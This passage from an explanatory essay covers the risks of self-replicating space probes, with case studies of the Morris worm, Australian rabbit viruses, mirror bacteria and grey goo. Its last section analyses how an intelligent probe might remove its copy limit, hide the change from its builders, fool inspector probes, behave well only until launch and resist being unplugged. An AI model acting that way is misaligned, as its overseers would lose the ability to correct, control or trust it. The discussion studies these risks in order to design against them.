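If probes relay orders to one another, a forged command could spread through the fleet. Ellery and Eiben's ban on transmissions between machines would prevent this, although they intended it to stop them from combining their computing power. Narrowness offers little protection, because a narrow probe obeys any order that passes its check, even one to mine its builders' habitats, unless a fixed rule forbids it.

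### Factory ships and sterile probes

Builders can avoid most of these problems by separating exploration from replication. A factory ship would travel from star to star and build sterile probes, which explore but cannot copy themselves. A reader commenting on Marinko's essay suggests such "mother-factories" and concedes that they would take longer to populate the Galaxy.

The idea has precedents in nanotechnology and biology. Freitas and Merkle recommend keeping replicators in a controlled factory and releasing only their simpler products, which cannot replicate. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports that Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book raised the fear of runaway microscopic replicators, concluded in a later paper that large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. The body also works partly this way, according to *On the need for self-replicating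 nanotech assemblers*. Bone marrow makes red blood cells, which do not replicate.

The time needed depends on the number of ships. About 130 stars lie within 20 light years of a typical stop. Suppose a ship takes 200 years to build 130 probes, one for each star, and 300 years to fly 30 light years to its next stop. Visiting a hundred billion stars would take one ship about 380 billion years, or 28 times the age of the Universe. A thousand ships would need 380 million years, only slightly longer than Tipler's estimate for self-replicating probes.

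The delay is easier to accept for a smaller region. A thousand ships could send probes to the ten million stars within 1,000 light years in about 38,000 years, compared with a little over 10,000 years for probes that copy themselves in five years. The builders would have to pay for a thousand ships instead of one, but a fault in a sterile probe could not spread, because the probe cannot copy itself. Only the thousand ships could start runaway copying.

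The ships would not be completely safe. To cover the Galaxy, each would have to make about 770,000 stops and replace every part of itself many times. A ship that can make all its own spare parts can also make the parts for a second ship, so only the lack of an instruction to assemble them would prevent copying. The builders could restore a physical barrier by leaving each ship unable to make one essential part and giving it a fixed stock of that part. Stocking a thousand ships is far more practical than supplying a hundred billion probes, but each ship would stop working when its spares ran out.

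## What have replicators without minds done when they escaped on Earth?

Nobody has tested a generation counter or a recall signal on a real probe. But people have released other replicators, and several spread far beyond what anyone had planned, without needing any intelligence. How they escaped, and what kept others in place, is the best available evidence on whether simple replicators are safe.

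### A worm with a rule against overcrowding

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It spread over the Internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal judgment that upheld his conviction, Morris wanted to show how poor the network's security was. He meant the worm to spread widely, take up little computing time and stay unnoticed.

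Morris limited the number of copies of the worm in two ways. The worm checked whether a computer was already running a copy, and if so, it did not add another. Shutting down a computer, which typically happened every week or two, also stopped any copy running on it. However, Morris worried that other programmers could keep the worm out by making their computers falsely report that they already had a copy, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

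The program worked a little differently from the rule the judges describe. Spafford studied reconstructions of its code and found in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) that one worm in seven, picked at random, never checked for other copies and so became, in his word, "immortal". When two of the others met, one would quit, but only after a long spell of guessing passwords. Spafford explains in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that the check could also fail on heavily loaded computers, and some worms then ran indefinitely. The limit therefore worked worst on the computers that already had the most copies.

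A rough calculation shows how much depended on the rate of reinfection. Suppose that every attempt to infect a computer succeeds, that one new worm in seven is immortal, and that the computer restarts once a week:

| Attempts reaching one computer | Immortal worms after a week |
|---|---|
| 1 a day | 1 |
| 1 an hour | 24 |
| 30 an hour | 720 |

The last rate was observed at the University of Chicago, where a computer logged more than 225 attempts between midnight and half past seven in the morning, or about 720 a day. Not every attempt succeeded, and a computer would seize up long before it held 720 worms. But a weekly restart keeps the number of worms down only if attempts come about once a day. At the University of Utah, the load on one machine, which normally averaged below 10, rose to 100 within about an hour of infection.

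Nobody officially counted the computers the worm infected. The press reported 6,000. *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989) traces that figure to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a percentage somebody then applied to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated 1,000 to 3,000. The worm destroyed no files, but computer experts told Hoy and colleagues that a few changes to the program would have let it do so.

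People stopped the worm quickly. Programmers at Berkeley published the first remedies within 12 hours of its discovery, many sites disconnected themselves, and most had removed the worm after two days. A few surviving copies were still attempting to infect computers in early December. Morris and a friend at Harvard also tried to recall the worm with an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late. A runaway replicator can therefore block its own recall, even when every receiver works, if the order has to travel over a channel that the replicator is using.

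Runaway copying resulted from a specification error, in the terms used for probes, and not from a copying error. Every worm followed the rule Morris had written, so checking them against the original design would have found no faults. Morris had weakened the limit on copying to stop outsiders from switching the worm off, and the builders of a probe would have the same reason to make it ignore some orders to stop.

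### Rabbits, and the viruses sent after them

Domestic rabbits sometimes escaped in Australia but failed to survive in the bush, according to *Deliberate introduction of the European rabbit, Oryctolagus cuniculus, into Australia*. The wild rabbits that settlers later brought in to shoot did survive. PestSmart's *Key facts about rabbit biocontrol in Australia* dates the first successful releases to between 1857 and 1860, and adds that rabbits had driven farmers off some farms by 1881. *Deliberate introduction* dates the introduction to 1879, which would leave only two years for that to happen.

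The rabbits spread over all of Australia except the tropics. Traps and fences were the main limits on them, but these lapsed during the Second World War because there were too few men to maintain them. By the late 1940s, after several wet years, there were about 600 million rabbits. If they had all descended from a hundred founders, the population would have doubled fewer than 23 times.

In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus, which killed 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Rabbits with inherited resistance survived and bred, and within a year the virus had become slightly less deadly. Much later, tests on viruses from wild rabbits showed that most had become deadlier than the original strain. By 1995 Australia had about 300 million rabbits, and the number was rising. The virus, like hunter probes that can live only on their prey, had reduced its target without wiping it out.

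Australian scientists were by then testing a second virus, which causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease. They imported it under quarantine in 1991, and in March 1995 they began a trial on Wardang Island, four kilometres off the coast of South Australia. According to *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease and the biological control of wild rabbits* (Cooke and Fenner, 2002), the scientists wanted to know how humanely the virus killed, whether it would spread among wild rabbits in natural warrens, and how long it would persist.

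The researchers took elaborate precautions. An electrified fence surrounded the 50-hectare enclosure, and two more fences surrounded each one-hectare test site within it. Staff disinfected their boots and changed their clothes when they crossed a barrier. The researchers kept a 300-metre-wide strip around the enclosure free of rabbits, and fitted every test rabbit with a radio collar so that they could find and remove its body within a day of its death. To guard against insects, they used insecticide in the burrows, treated the swamps against mosquitoes and set traps for flies.

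The virus escaped anyway. MLA's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996), a study for the Australian livestock industry, links the escape to an experiment that began on 13 September 1995. A few days later, warm weather brought out more insects, and the wind was blowing in the direction the virus spread. Blowflies trapped just outside the quarantine area on 24 September carried the virus. Staff found the first infected rabbit outside the area on 29 September, then poisoned and fumigated most of the rabbits on the island.

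That was probably already too late. *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease* (Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the virus reached the mainland on 1 October, two days after that first discovery. Nobody found a dead rabbit there until 12 October. By about then, the virus may also have reached two places more than 300 kilometres from the island. Samples from one of these, Yunta, matched the island's virus exactly, while those from the point on the mainland nearest the island differed slightly. The simplest explanation, according to MLA, is that the virus travelled straight from the island to Yunta, in which case killing every rabbit on the nearby coast would not have prevented that.

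By December the virus was in Queensland. Story, Berman and colleagues calculated that it advanced there by at least 91 kilometres a month (*The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) populations*, 2004). At one site in South Australia it killed 95 per cent of the rabbits in a single month, according to Mutze, Cooke and Alexander (*The Initial Impact of Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease on European Rabbit Populations*, 1998). Across the country the number of rabbits fell by 60 per cent.

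Outbreaks of this virus have continued ever since it escaped, although summer heat slowed it down and, in cooler, wetter regions, a harmless relative gives rabbits partial and temporary immunity. The authorities officially adopted the virus in 1996. The escape embarrassed the institutions that ran the trial but did the country little harm, since they had hoped for the same result from a planned release, and the escape only produced it earlier and without approval.

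The virus escaped without needing to evolve, because its keepers had left one route open. They had fenced in the rabbits and controlled their own movements, but had done too little to control flies. They also had only two days between the first clear sign of trouble and the virus's probable crossing to the mainland. A distance limit on probes would have the same weakness if it relied on the builders to notice a breach and respond.

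### Replicators that stayed within bounds

Famous escapes are a biased sample, because replicators that don't spread seldom attract attention. Even the rabbit virus, which crossed the sea and then a continent, remained a disease of European rabbits. Before the trial, scientists exposed 31 other species to it, including native rodents, marsupials, birds and a lizard, and none became ill. Only kiwis produced antibodies, after very large doses.

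In December 1988, a shipment of 18 tonnes of rabbit meat from China carried rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus to Mexico. The Mexican authorities eradicated the outbreak, and Cooke and Fenner attribute their success to the absence of wild European rabbits in the country. In Europe, where wild rabbits were common, the virus became permanently established.

The Morris worm was also limited in what it could infect, since it could run on only two types of computer, both with versions of the Unix operating system from Berkeley. Worms attacked machines at the University of Pennsylvania 210 times in 12 hours without infecting any. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) notes that the worm did not spread beyond the Internet, although gateways led to other networks.

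Between 1979 and 1981, researchers at the Xerox laboratory in Palo Alto had built useful worms that moved among the laboratory's computers and divided work between them. Some "did 'get away'" during the tests, according to Spafford, but the researchers had prepared a special message to stop every worm on the network. Their recall succeeded, unlike Morris's, partly because they had designed the worms to stop when they received the message and partly because all the computers belonged to one laboratory.

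Farming depends on replicators that do not spread beyond human control. Maize covers a large part of the world's farmland but hardly ever grows wild, because its seeds stay attached to the cob inside a husk and people have to separate and plant them. The domestic rabbits that died out in the Australian bush similarly depended on people.

In most of these cases, the replicator lacked something it needed, such as a host, a suitable computer or a farmer. The limits that failed were a rule in a program and a barrier around a site. This gives some support for building probes that need a part they cannot make, and for trusting that limit more than a counter. There are too few cases, chosen too haphazardly, to estimate a failure rate for either kind of limit.

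### The warning against mirror bacteria

Scientists have also judged some replicators too dangerous to make. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules in known organisms. Nobody can make one yet, and the scientists expected it to take at least ten years. They feared that immune systems and natural predators would largely fail to recognize such bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and plants with little resistance.

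They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. Adamala had earlier worked towards a mirror cell herself. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called mirror life a potentially existential threat in its Doomsday Clock statement and said the international community still had no plan for it.

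Adamala and her co-authors concluded that mirror bacteria should not be built, as Sagan and Newman had concluded about probes. They considered built-in safeguards, but thought these could fail or that somebody could remove them. Abstaining is more realistic for mirror bacteria than for probes, because only a few laboratories could attempt the work and they are all on one planet. The warning is a forecast, so it isn't another example of an escape. But it shows that biologists can judge a mindless replicator to be a danger to the whole biosphere simply because the usual checks on its growth would be missing.

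### The grey goo debate

The best-known warning about mindless machines is in Drexler's 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. He imagined a microscopic replicator in a bottle of chemicals that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler added that the chemicals would run out long before then. He was more worried about replicators that could live on the same things as organisms. He wrote that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

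Drexler called such replicators grey goo, though they need not be grey or gooey. He used the name to emphasize that success in competition does not make a replicator valuable, since it could displace all other life and still be less interesting than a species of crabgrass.

Robert Freitas tested the scenario in 2000 in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*. Ecophagy means eating the environment. He assumed that replicators would use about 100 million joules to convert each kilogram of living matter, and nearly all of that energy would end up as heat. If M is the mass they consume and t is the time they take, they give off heat at an average rate of

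P = 10⁸ × M / t

so replicators that work ten times as fast heat the planet ten times as strongly. Freitas calculated that if they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would be easier to detect. He concluded that people who kept a careful watch could notice any of the outbreaks he examined early enough to fight it.

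His result makes destruction within days look much less likely, but the protection depends on people noticing the heat. At another star there might be nobody to notice it and no climate for it to disturb. The energy requirement would not limit probes much either. If processing a kilogram of asteroid also takes 100 million joules, a 1,000-ton probe needs 10¹⁴ joules to build a copy. Over five years that averages about 630 kilowatts, roughly the output of six car engines.

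In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturers don't need free-living replicators. A desktop-sized factory could use specialized machines fixed in place, with conveyors carrying parts between them, to make the parts for more factories. It would depend on outside supplies. A machine that had to find its own materials and energy would be more complicated and less efficient, so a manufacturer would have no reason to develop one, though somebody might still build one as a weapon.

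Their argument is a good answer to the fear that ordinary industry might create grey goo by accident. It is much less reassuring about self-replicating probes, because a probe's builders do have a reason to make it independent.

### How far the comparison reaches

Organisms can evolve because they descend from a very long line of replicators that evolved, but a machine need not be evolvable. *The Next Evolution* notes that many researchers who design self-replicators for manufacturing try to prevent evolution. The description of a narrow probe can also carry checks that no rabbit or virus has. The changes in the myxoma virus and the Avida programs are therefore a poor guide to a well-checked fleet.

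But this difference removes only part of the danger. The Morris worm could not evolve, and the rabbit virus did not need to evolve to escape from its island. Evolution changes a replicator over many generations, but a bad rule or an overlooked route can let it escape in the first few.

The other advantage of organisms is that many of them find food almost everywhere. The rabbits had a continent of grass, and the second virus to infect them had 300 million rabbits. A designer could make a machine that needs something rare. But *The Next Evolution* explains that a replicator that leaves much of the work of copying to its environment can be simple, while one that controls more of the process itself can reproduce in a wider variety of places. A probe has to reproduce in star systems that its builders have never seen, so it needs to control more of the process. Its builders could leave out evolvability,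 which a narrow probe doesn't need, but they could not leave out the ability to use ordinary asteroids as raw material, even if they also made the probe depend on a stock of parts from home.

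## Can a narrow probe cope with what its designers did not foresee?

The Morris worm and the rabbit virus both escaped because their makers overlooked something. The designers of a self-replicating probe would probably overlook far more, because the probe would have to work in star systems that nobody has visited. A narrow probe has only the responses its designers thought to include. If one of those responses is wrong, accurate copying spreads the mistake to the whole fleet.

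### A mistake in every copy

Comparing copies with the original cannot reveal a specification error, because the original already contains it. If a copying fault affected one probe in a million, a fleet of 100 billion would contain 100,000 faulty probes. A specification error would affect virtually all 100 billion, and more accurate copying would leave fewer probes without it.

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its first Ariane 5 rocket to an error of this kind on 4 June 1996. The rocket's guidance software came from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. As a result, one number exceeded 32,767, the largest value the software could store in the 16 bits set aside for it. The guidance unit shut down, and its backup could not take over because it ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. This left the rocket with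 no guidance information 37 seconds after the engine ignition sequence began, and it veered off course, broke up and destroyed itself.

The official inquiry blamed "specification and design errors" in the guidance software, according to ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) instead blames a failure to work out what the new rocket and its environment required. If that is right, better programming alone would not have saved the rocket. Working out the requirements would be even harder for probe designers, who would have to do it for billions of unexplored star systems.

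Extra copies don't protect against a shared mistake. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, a mathematical paper on how anything could last forever, shows why with the example of backing up data. Suppose the owner adds one hard drive a year and replaces any that fail. If each drive has a probability q of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that the data survive forever is

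(1 − q)(1 − q²)(1 − q³)…

Even if half the drives fail every year (q = 0.5), this comes to about 29 per cent. But if there is also a constant yearly chance ε that one event destroys every drive, the chance of surviving n years is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows, however many drives there are. A hundred billion identical probes could likewise all fail from one cause, because they share a weakness, as the two identical guidance units on Ariane 5 did.

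### Ten thousand living worlds

A shared mistake could also harm others while the probes themselves keep working. Suppose that probes visit 10¹¹ star systems, that one system in 10,000 has a living world, and that the probes may mine any world where their detector finds no life. If the detector misses one living world in 1,000, the number that the probes treat as ore is

10¹¹ × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10,000

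The figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows how common life is. No probe in the example has changed or broken down, and a detector that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would be remarkably accurate.

Repeating the test would help if the detector misses those worlds at random, for example because of noise in the measurements. Two independent tests would both fail in only one case in a million, which would reduce the number of lost worlds to ten. But if the detector is designed to detect the wrong chemistry, repeating the test will give the same wrong answer. A second detector of a different design would help, unless its designers had the same mistaken idea of what life is like.

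Testing the detector in advance would be difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one living world in 1,000, its designers would have to try it on about 3,000 randomly chosen living worlds without a miss, and humans know of only one. The designers could test it on deserts, ocean vents and simulated planets, but these reflect either life on Earth or their own guesses about life elsewhere.

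The builders might still correct the mistake after launch. About ten million stars lie within 1,000 light years of home, and on the figures above, the expected number of living worlds the probes miss among them is one. Suppose they miss it at the edge of this region, after travelling for 10,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light, and send their raw measurements home. The builders receive the data 1,000 years later, recognize the mistake and broadcast a correction. It reaches the leading probes about 1,220 light years from home. By then, the expected number of missed worlds has risen only to about two. Because the probes are identical, the same correction works for all of them.

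For this to work, someone at home must still be examining the data after 11,000 years and must notice what the detector missed. A probe that reported only "no life" would give the builders no reason to look again. The probes must also accept new instructions, despite the risk of hijacking.

### Wiley's case for brilliant probes

A sufficiently intelligent probe might notice such mistakes itself. Wiley thinks that writers who fear self-replicating probes underestimate how intelligent the probes could be. He calls this "biological bias", the belief that computers cannot match the intellectual power, generality or richness of human thought. He argues that people with this bias may accept the idea of machine intelligence but then raise objections that apply only to much cruder machines.

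He describes three ways in which probes could begin to multiply like a cancer:

1. A malevolent civilization deliberately releases probes that multiply without limit.
2. A civilization slightly more advanced than ours recklessly adds self-replication to a probe that is otherwise like those we build today.
3. A civilization at least a thousand years ahead of us builds a brilliant probe to explore the Galaxy for benevolent purposes.

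Wiley dismisses the case of a malevolent civilization because neither side of the debate has it in mind. In his reading, Sagan and Newman imagine a crude probe and Tipler's supporters imagine a brilliant one, which explains most of their disagreement. He sides with Tipler, arguing that a probe from a very advanced civilization should be at least as intelligent as a human, and probably much more so. It could examine itself and investigate problems, and it "should easily recognize when one of its offspring is severely and harmfully abnormal".

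Wiley then proposes testing any argument against such probes by imagining a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the Galaxy in place of the machines. If we cannot imagine the humans causing the predicted disaster, Wiley argues, we should dismiss the possibility that the probes would.

The test helps counter the assumption that every machine follows its instructions blindly. Human explorers who found a strange chemical cycle on a moon would probably stop to study it, even if their life detector found nothing. They would understand that the detector was meant to protect living things and could see that it might have failed, while a narrow probe would have only the detector's result to go on.

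But the test assumes that the probe shares the explorers' aims. Wise humans would refrain from turning a living world into probes because they care about life, or about what their colleagues and descendants would think of them. A machine could reason just as well without caring about either, so it might mine the world even if it correctly recognized life there. Wiley assumes good aims in his third scenario by making the mission benevolent, but benevolent builders could still fail to give a probe their aims, or to ensure that it kept them.

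A group of human explorers also has more than one mind, so one of them may object to a plan that the others have accepted. If all the probes begin with copies of the same mind, a parent may share its offspring's blind spots, and agreement among a thousand probes may be little better evidence that a plan is sound than the judgement of one. Different experiences could make their judgements more independent, but only by letting the probes diverge from the original mind.

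Wiley's scenarios also leave out a careful civilization that builds a narrow probe. He pairs simple machines with reckless builders and intelligent machines with benevolent ones, so we cannot tell from his scenarios whether intelligence or care makes the difference. A simple probe could carry Tipler's built-in restriction against altered copies just as well as an intelligent one. But the restriction is useless against a specification error, and Wiley's case for intelligence is much stronger there.

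### Too rigid or too changeable

The builders could instead let the probes adapt to what they find, but Eubanks argues that this creates a dilemma. A self-replicating probe builds copies from raw materials, so in principle it can completely alter its own construction. If errors occur, the probes may evolve and even come back to compete with their makers. If engineers prevent mutation, the probes cannot adapt to unexpected conditions. Eubanks suggests that there may be no "sweet spot" in between, which could explain why probes have not spread through the Galaxy.

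His argument rests on a simple survival game. On each turn, the environment is favourable, deadly or neutral, and the player, without knowing which, must either engage with it or pass. Engaging adds a year of life if the environment is favourable and kills the player if it is deadly. The player gains and loses nothing by passing, and may pass as often as it likes.

A fire, the simplest player, always engages, so it goes out on the first deadly turn. A more complex player might learn that odd-numbered turns are favourable and engage only on those. In one of Eubanks's examples, this rule works until turn 999, which is deadly, as is every later odd multiple of 999. Identical players that follow the rule die together. A varied population survives because some of its members happen to pass on that turn. A single intelligent player survives only if it works out the deeper pattern in time.

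Narrow probes with exact copying have neither of these protections, because they don't vary and cannot work out a pattern that their designers missed. But the dilemma is less strict than Eubanks makes it, because a probe can change its behavior without changing the description it passes on. Its designers could give it a thousand responses to different conditions, and every copy would inherit them all. Such a probe would cope with more conditions than a rigid one without evolving, but it would still fail where none of its responses fitted.

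The worst result in the game is the player's own death. A probe that dies in unfamiliar conditions is a loss to the mission but no longer a threat to anyone. A probe that mines a living world by mistake would do well in the game, because it gains the material for another copy. The important question for builders who care most about control is therefore whether unfamiliar conditions make the probe stop or leave it running on false information.

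### Which missions need judgement?

How often a probe meets unfamiliar conditions depends on its mission. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, describe four types of probe:

| Type | Mission | Main mental tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Carry out a planned study of a system with known properties | Recognize images and signals |
| Philosopher | Plan and carry out research in an unexplored system, and perhaps build replicas | The Explorer's tasks, plus forming and testing hypotheses |
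| Founder | Build habitats for humans, or alter a whole planet | The Philosopher's tasks, plus finding resources, designing, building and testing |
| Ambassador | Make first contact with extraterrestrials | The Philosopher's tasks, plus translation and conversation |

The Explorer is close to a narrow probe. Its design builds on today's spacecraft, and it can make spare parts from designs it already has. Before it leaves, astronomers will have studied its target remotely and set detailed objectives. It still has to make some decisions by itself, such as how to handle a breakdown or which of its smaller probes should transmit first.

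To compare the probes, Hein and Baxter use a measure of general intelligence by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In simplified form it is

Π = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(μ, g)

Here μ is an environment and g a goal, ν and γ are their respective weights, and V is the machine's expected score, from 0 to 1, for achieving that goal in that environment. The sum covers every combination of environment and goal. Hein and Baxter assume that an Explorer trained on the Solar System will score close to zero in any environment sufficiently unlike it. A 3D printer on board would give the probe more possible actions but wouldn't remove this limit, because its designers would still have chosen those actions in advance. More options can even make things worse. In their example, a probe prints a larger telescope, which shifts its centre of mass, makes it burn more fuel and shortens its life.

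The measure is less informative about safety. Because no result can score below zero, a probe that stops in an unfamiliar system and one that mines a living world there by mistake could both score zero. A probe could also score 0.9999 overall if it performed perfectly in 9,999 equally weighted systems and destroyed something irreplaceable in the 10,000th.

The Philosopher can cope with more because it can design things as well as build them. It might analyse the local materials, propose several designs for an airtight hull, and test small prototypes before building the real one. One version would rewrite its own program whenever it could prove that the change would improve its results. It could even set its own goals, which is a different kind of danger.

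Hein and Baxter discuss self-replicating probes in their Philosopher category, because the main challenge for a replicator's intelligence is to adapt its design to the resources of each system. Asteroids, comets and moons differ in composition and in how easily a machine can mine them. In Hein and Baxter's comparison of mental tasks, however, only the Founder has to find resources, process them and build with them. A self-replicating probe needs at least some version of all three skills, so even a probe that only takes pictures and copies itself must do more than an Explorer can.

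A probe doesn't necessarily have to be general to cope with what its designers did not foresee. Hein and Baxter think that high-performance narrow intelligence could in principle handle most missions, and that broad abilities become necessary for tasks such as the Founder's. Designers can also make copying less demanding. Sintering, which heats loose material until its grains fuse, works on many kinds of soil, while each high-purity metal or alloy needs its own specialized process. A narrow probe could use sintering wherever possible, although the parts may be weaker.

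General intelligence would also make each copy harder to build. Hein and Baxter estimate that a probe of the 2050s with the computing power of a human brain would weigh about 260 tonnes, including 40 tonnes of computers, 100 tonnes of solar cells and 100 tonnes of radiators. The estimate depends on computers continuing to improve rapidly. If it is roughly right, each copy would need 40 tonnes of computer components, which Marinko considers among the hardest parts for a replicator to make.

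A narrow probe may be good enough for mapping a star system and building copies of itself from familiar kinds of asteroid. Using it to seed life, alter a planet or negotiate with the planet's inhabitants would be much riskier, because much of what it would encounter in those tasks is unforeseen and its mistakes may be permanent.

### Can a narrow probe play safe?

Defenders of narrow probes can reply that a machine doesn't have to understand a situation to stay out of it. It could stop when unsure, mine only lifeless asteroids, and leave everything else alone. Its builders could accept that many probes would achieve nothing as a result.

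Mars rovers already halt or back away from unexpected obstacles, and other spacecraft enter a "safe mode" after a fault and wait for instructions. Hein and Baxter don't think waiting for orders would be practical for a probe at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, where an answer would take almost nine years. But a replicator on an asteroid has no deadline, and if it waited forever, the builders would lose only one site.

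Stopping partway through a task can be dangerous. Ariane 5's guidance units stopped when they could not process a number, and this destroyed the rocket. A probe that stopped while moving an asteroid might leave it on a collision course with a planet. Designers would have to give the probe a safe way to abandon each task and forbid any task it could not abandon safely.

A harder problem is that a probe has to detect its own uncertainty. The detector in the example misses 10,000 worlds because it finds nothing unusual there. Lowering its threshold for reporting life would save some of them, and the extra false reports would be acceptable. If it falsely reported life in one lifeless system in ten, the probes would still have 90 billion systems to use. But no threshold would catch life that leaves no trace in anything the detector measures.

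A better rule would let the probe mine only bodies that match a short list, such as small, airless asteroids of known composition, rather than every world where it finds no life. An unfamiliar world would then be off limits even if the detector found nothing. Suppose life inhabits a listed asteroid in one in a million of the ten million living systems. That leaves ten systems at risk. If the detector misses life in one case in 1,000, the expected loss falls from 10,000 living worlds to 0.01, or about a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing one.

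The improvement depends on the list and on how the probe applies it. A space habitat inside a hollowed-out asteroid might match every entry. Taking all the metal from a lifeless belt would harm any species that might have used it later. The rule also excludes the large moons that Ellery prefers as factory sites, some of which may have life beneath their ice. In systems without suitable asteroids, the probe could not copy itself at all.

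The builders can tolerate such losses. Ivliev (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a machine, unlike a human colony, can wait for long periods and "fail in large numbers". He imagines ten-kilogram probes and thinks partial replication, repairs and spare parts would be enough to spread them. Ellery likewise notes that the expansion continues as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail. If each successful probe makes three copies and half of them stop or break down, each generation is still 50% larger than the last. A generation first exceeds 10¹¹ probes after 63 generations, compared with 24 if no probe is lost.

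Ivliev calls his version bounded growth. Each successful probe produces two or three new ones, and the builders can still shut down every probe. But that rate is enough to fill the Galaxy, so the bound has to come from a stopping rule or from shutdown orders, which may arrive too late.

Stopping many probes as a precaution also gives an advantage to any probe that no longer stops. Suppose half the sound probes stop because they don't recognize the system they have reached, although most of them could have copied themselves there. A line that lost this stopping rule through a heritable change would grow almost twice as fast per generation. After 20 generations, it could have nearly a million times as many descendants as a sound line of the same age, if there were enough unoccupied systems.

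The checks on the stored description should make such a change very rare, but the builders would have to protect the stopping rule as carefully as the limit on copying. They could also reduce the advantage of probes without the rule by sending probes only to systems that astronomers have already studied, as Hein and Baxter suggest for the Explorer. If sound probes then stopped at one system in ten, a line without the rule would have about eight times as many descendants as a sound line after 20 generations.

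## What dangers would general intelligence add, and can they be designed out?

A generally intelligent probe could remove its own stopping rule. Suppose its builders ask it to map as many star systems as possible and set its generation counter to 24. A probe in the last generation can see that more copies would map more systems and that only the counter prevents them. It can work out how the counter functions and design offspring without one. If it expects its builders to object, it can leave the change out of its reports.

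### Removing a limit on purpose

The checks that protect a stored description work well against accidents, but a probe that redesigns its offspring can calculate the check number that matches the new design. The builders could sign the description with a secret key kept at home, so that no probe could sign an altered version. However, the parent also builds its offspring's checker and could build one that accepts any signature.

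Inspection by other probes is harder to evade, because the defector did not build them. The other probes could demand a signed description from every newcomer and dismantle any without one. But a careful defector could show them an unaltered copy of the original description while its factory worked from a different one, so the inspectors would have to examine the factory itself.

The inspectors might also agree with the defector. Copying faults occur at random, but if all the probes start with the same mind, a mistaken argument that persuades one to drop the limit will probably persuade others in similar circumstances. If those circumstances arise in one star system in a thousand, about 100 million of 10¹¹ probes could reach the same conclusion without communicating.

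Tests before launch would not prove that a generally intelligent probe is safe. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent may cooperate only because cooperation currently serves its aims, and may turn on people as soon as its situation changes. Launch is such a change for a probe, because nobody at its destination can stop it. The builders might test the probe on a simulated voyage. If it could never be sure that a voyage was real, it would have some reason to respect its limits even at another star, but that reason would weaken as centuries passed and nobody ended the test.

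### Why most aims favour survival and resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that giving the probe a harmless aim would not be enough to avoid these problems. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to develop certain "drives" unless their designers explicitly counteracted them.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) later used the example of a robot whose only aim is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It would play better with more computing power and money, so it has a reason to acquire both. Scattering copies of itself would protect it against local damage. Because most resources are in space, it also has a reason to explore space and to reach each region before anyone else.

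Bostrom generalizes the argument in two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a brilliant probe isn't necessarily wise, contrary to the assumption behind Wiley's case for such probes. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that most intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples are surviving, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

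He expects a superintelligent agent without rivals to expand in all directions using self-replicating probes, because it would need to build only the first successful one itself. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to defend it.

Impatience would not necessarily stop the expansion. Suppose the agent values anything that happens t years from now at e^(−rt) times its present value. If a probe launched then costs C and gathers resources worth V, the agent compares

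V × e^(−rt) with C × e^(−rt)

The factor e^(−rt) is the same on both sides, so a launch that is worthwhile now will also be worthwhile in 100 million years. The delay between launch and arrival lowers V by the same proportion whenever the launch happens.

A modest aim doesn't guarantee modest behavior either. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to check that there really are 32, as long as the resources cost it nothing and it has nothing better to do. A probe that has to map one star system could behave the same way. Suppose its map has a 1 per cent chance of containing an error, and each new survey halves that chance. The nth survey then improves the chance of a correct map by

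0.01 / 2ⁿ

which is never zero. If the builders make each survey count as a loss of one millionth of the mission's value, the probe stops after 13 surveys. The builders can therefore give it a reason to stop, but they have to put a sensible price on the resources of systems they have never seen.

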